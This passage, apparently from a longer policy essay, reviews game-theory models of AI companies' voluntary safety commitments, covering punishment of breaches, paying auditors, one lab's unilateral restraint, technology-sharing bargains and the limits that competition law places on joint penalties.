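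Anthropic's new condition is also an exit option, because it depends on how close the rival is, not on whether the rival has kept its word. A competitor that followed every safety rule but was only a month behind would release Anthropic from pausing just as a reckless one would, so the competitor would gain nothing by following the rules. The condition may seldom require a pause, because since GPT-4 no model has led Epoch AI's index for much more than three months.

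Exit options still protect a company from being the only one that complies, which makes it safer to commit. To deter breaches as well, a company would have to state what counts as a breach, what evidence it would accept, how it would respond and under what conditions it would end that response.

### Punishing only those who promised

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who can choose whether to promise to act safely and are punished only if they break that promise. Two developers race for a large prize over about 100 rounds. Taking safety precautions slightly reduces a developer's payoff each round. A developer that skips them avoids this loss and moves s times as fast, but has a probability p of losing everything in a disaster.

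The prize is so large that the other payoffs hardly matter. In units of the prize per round, two safe developers get 1/2 each. Two unsafe developers get (1 − p)s/2 each, because they work s times as fast but lose everything with probability p. Both would therefore do better by developing safely if p > 1 − 1/s.

An unsafe developer facing a safe one expects (1 − p)s and leaves its rival with almost nothing. Han and colleagues assume that developers copy whoever does better. Safe conduct then tends to spread only if it does better on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents, which requires p > 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, there are three zones:

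- Below a 33% risk of disaster, both developers do better by taking the risk, and they take it.
- Between 33% and 78%, both would be better off safe, but unsafe conduct spreads.
- Above 78%, safe conduct spreads without any help.

Before each race, the developers can agree to be safe, and the agreement stands only if both accept. Han and colleagues compare five strategies:

1. **AS-in** accepts the agreement and keeps it, but leaves punishment to others. Without an agreement it is unsafe.
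2. **AS-out** makes no promise but is always safe.
3. **AU-in** accepts the agreement and breaks it.
4. **AU-out** makes no promise and is always unsafe.
5. **PS** accepts the agreement, keeps it and punishes a partner that breaks it. Without an agreement it is unsafe.

Under peer punishment, PS slows the cheat but also loses some speed. Under institutional punishment, an outside body slows the cheat without slowing the other developer, and the model no longer includes PS.

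With peer punishment, the most common strategy when the risk is low is to stay out of the agreement and act unsafely (AU-out). In the lower part of the middle zone, it is to join, act safely and punish cheats (PS), and when the risk is high, it is to stay out but act safely (AS-out). In the middle zone, safe conduct is most widespread when punishment slows punishers much less than cheats. When it slows both equally, some cheats survive. Institutional punishment produces similar results, but works less well in the middle zone if the penalty is small.

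Han and colleagues compare this with punishing every unsafe developer, whether or not it made a promise. If punishment is effective and sets the punisher back only a little, it discourages risks that would have benefited both developers. If it sets the punisher back a lot, much unsafe conduct remains in the middle zone. The voluntary agreement does better there partly because PS plays safe only with developers that promise to do the same, so AU-out can't take advantage of it. The companies' exit options could likewise keep rivals outside an agreement from taking advantage of those inside it.

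The result depends on punishment that AI companies may be unable to carry out. A developer in the model can directly slow its rival, but a real company would need some way to do this, such as control of the rival's chips. Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts to ensure compliance, but then the promises would no longer be purely voluntary. The model also lets a developer punish unsafe conduct from an earlier round and has no false alarms. If an 18-month contest were divided into 100 rounds, each round would last about five days, which is much less time than most of the detection methods described earlier would take.

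Also, a disaster in this model hurts only the developer that took the risk. Letting developers stay out of the agreement looks much less attractive if an unsafe AI system could harm everyone else, because even a fairly small risk might then be unacceptable.

### Paying inspectors when there is nothing to find

An outside body can punish a breach only if its inspectors keep checking for one. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators and the government pays those regulators an incentive. A regulator can be careful, which costs 1 unit and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, or careless, which costs nothing and catches nobody. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before they decide whether to be safe.

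A bounty pays the regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A vigilant incentive, as Bova and colleagues call it, pays the regulator unless it misses unsafe conduct it should have caught. The table shows a regulator's profit under each scheme when the payment is 1.2.

| How companies behave | Bounty: careful | Bounty: careless | Vigilant: careful | Vigilant: careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
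| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

A bounty above 1.67 makes careful work profitable for regulators while companies are unsafe. But once the companies comply, a careful regulator has nobody to catch and loses 1, however large the bounty. Regulators therefore stop investing, and the companies go back to being unsafe.

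The vigilant incentive fixes this in the middle row, where careful work changes what companies do. The incentive has to be larger than the extra cost of being careful, which is 1 here. In the simulations, many regulators become careful, but not all, because if companies get into the habit of being safe, a careless regulator earns more than a careful one (last row). Standards then slip and some companies become unsafe again.

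The remedy also needs someone to discover the breaches that the regulator missed, and Bova and colleagues accept that a government would have to monitor companies itself. If the government discovers only half of those breaches, a careless regulator keeps its payment half the time, so the payment has to exceed 2 instead of 1 to make careful work worthwhile.

The signatories of the White House accord could apply this to the auditors they hire. An auditor paid for each breach it found would have less reason to look once companies complied. The signatories could instead pay a steady fee and recover it if an employee or later investigation exposed a breach the auditor should have found. Because some secrets at AI companies have lasted more than a year, the right to recover the fee would have to last at least that long.

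### What one company's restraint achieves

A careful company can slow down by itself even if nobody responds to breaches. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company paused training, held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and has new requirements that slow its releases.

Gan's model suggests that this kind of restraint achieves little if rivals don't match it. In the model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for research. A faster lab is more likely to win a commercial prize, but it raises the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy all three labs' future profits.

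Another month of delay gives safety research more time and so reduces the danger. Let V be the amount by which it reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the risk of catastrophe added up over the whole contest. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint profits would slow them down until V fell to the discount rate r, or 0.25% a month. A racing lab accepts the delay only if

**V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π**

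N is the number of labs, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning. The first term is Nr because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second term is what a lab gains by taking the prize from its rivals. With three labs, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075 per month, the threshold is about 8.3%, or 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

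| Case | Share of computing spent on research | Length of the contest | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab adopts the common rule's 0.06% | 35% at the other two | 20 months for the other two | 57% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| All race, with 25% on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 16 months | 54% |

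If one lab almost stops its research, it achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would. Its rivals slow down somewhat, but they still have a prize to compete for.

The last row shows Gan's test of what safety audits could do. The White House accord sets no limit on speed, so each lab gains as much as before from going faster. If audits made every lab devote five times as much of its computing power to safety, the labs would use some of the extra safety to race harder. The risk would still fall by 21 percentage points, which is well worth having, but the race would be about two months shorter.

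These figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and then chooses κ to fit. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, the common rule would cut it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. If that starting chance were below about 12%, no value of κ would produce the assumed race. Gan also leaves customer revenue during the contest out of the labs' choices.

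For voluntary agreements, a more important assumption is that each lab chooses one research share and keeps it throughout. Labs can't watch each other and respond, so trigger strategies are impossible. Gan's conclusion that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold therefore applies only to pledges that nobody enforces. Gan acknowledges that observable leads and changing strategies could alter the results. The model better supports making a company's restraint conditional on its rivals' restraint than concluding that restraint can't last.

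### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Gan finds one other way to slow the race. If every lab published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and publishing would also help foreign rivals.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, proposes a more limited exchange between two countries. The leader continues its research and, each time it makes a discovery, shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. In return, the laggard does no research of its own and gives up trying to develop transformative AI first. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on. The model for this is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power.

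The leader could offer money instead of technology, but the laggard would have little reason to trust the offer. As the leader pulled further ahead, the laggard's threat to race would lose credibility, and the leader would stop paying. If the leader paid everything in advance, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to punish the leader if it stops sharing.

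The gap between the leader and the laggard has to be the right size for them to cooperate. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, where the stakes are high, both countries cooperate if the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard only one behind would rather try to win, and if it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to share. When the early benefits of AI are small, a large gap is enough to prevent a race because a distant laggard gives up.

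The basic model assumes that each country sees what the other does, but Stafford and Trager say two extensions show the bargain can work without perfect monitoring. They argue that a leader can hide a discovery only by not making money from it. A laggard might get away with a little secret research, but a large programme would require hiring and equipment that the leader would probably notice. They leave how much verification is needed to future research, so the model gives no detection deadline.

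AI companies would find this bargain hard to copy. The leading ones are closely matched, and a laggard is least willing to give up when the race is close. Few companies would agree to stop their own research permanently. Sharing technology could also shorten the response window, since a laggard that secretly resumed research would start from a better position. A narrower bargain might work better. Companies that kept a safety promise would get access to one another's security tools or test methods, and would lose it if they broke the promise. Urgent warnings would still have to go to companies that had lost access, so that the punishment did not make anyone's model more dangerous.

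### What competition law allows

Companies that jointly punish a rival may break competition law. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's guidance on group boycotts, a company acting alone may refuse to deal with another, but an agreement among competitors to do so may be illegal, especially if together they have market power. This could easily apply to the leading AI developers if they jointly cut off a defector's access to chips, cloud services or research.

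A joint decision to slow down also risks breaking competition law, because competitors that agree to delay their models limit what customers can buy. A penalty that delays a defector's next release has the same effect. Competition authorities look for the kind of monthly reports and compensation payments that helped cartels catch and punish cheats.

Safety standards have more protection from antitrust law. Gan cites 2025 Justice Department guidance on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers certain joint ventures and the development of standards. Courts judge these activities under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition instead of treating the arrangement as illegal in itself, but the activities are not exempt from antitrust law. The White House accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly to establish standards, and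 Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that even this may raise antitrust concerns.

The law therefore favours responses that each company chooses for itself. A developer could publish what it would do if an auditor confirmed a particular breach, and then do it without consulting the others. Rivals would know what to expect. But if several companies worked out their policies together, a court might treat those policies as one agreement. A government could write penalties that require joint action into law and impose them itself.

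Companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. They would need to do this before any breach occurred. If they waited until they detected one, and their lawyers then took 30 days to approve a response, the 44-day response delay in the earlier example would grow to 74 days.
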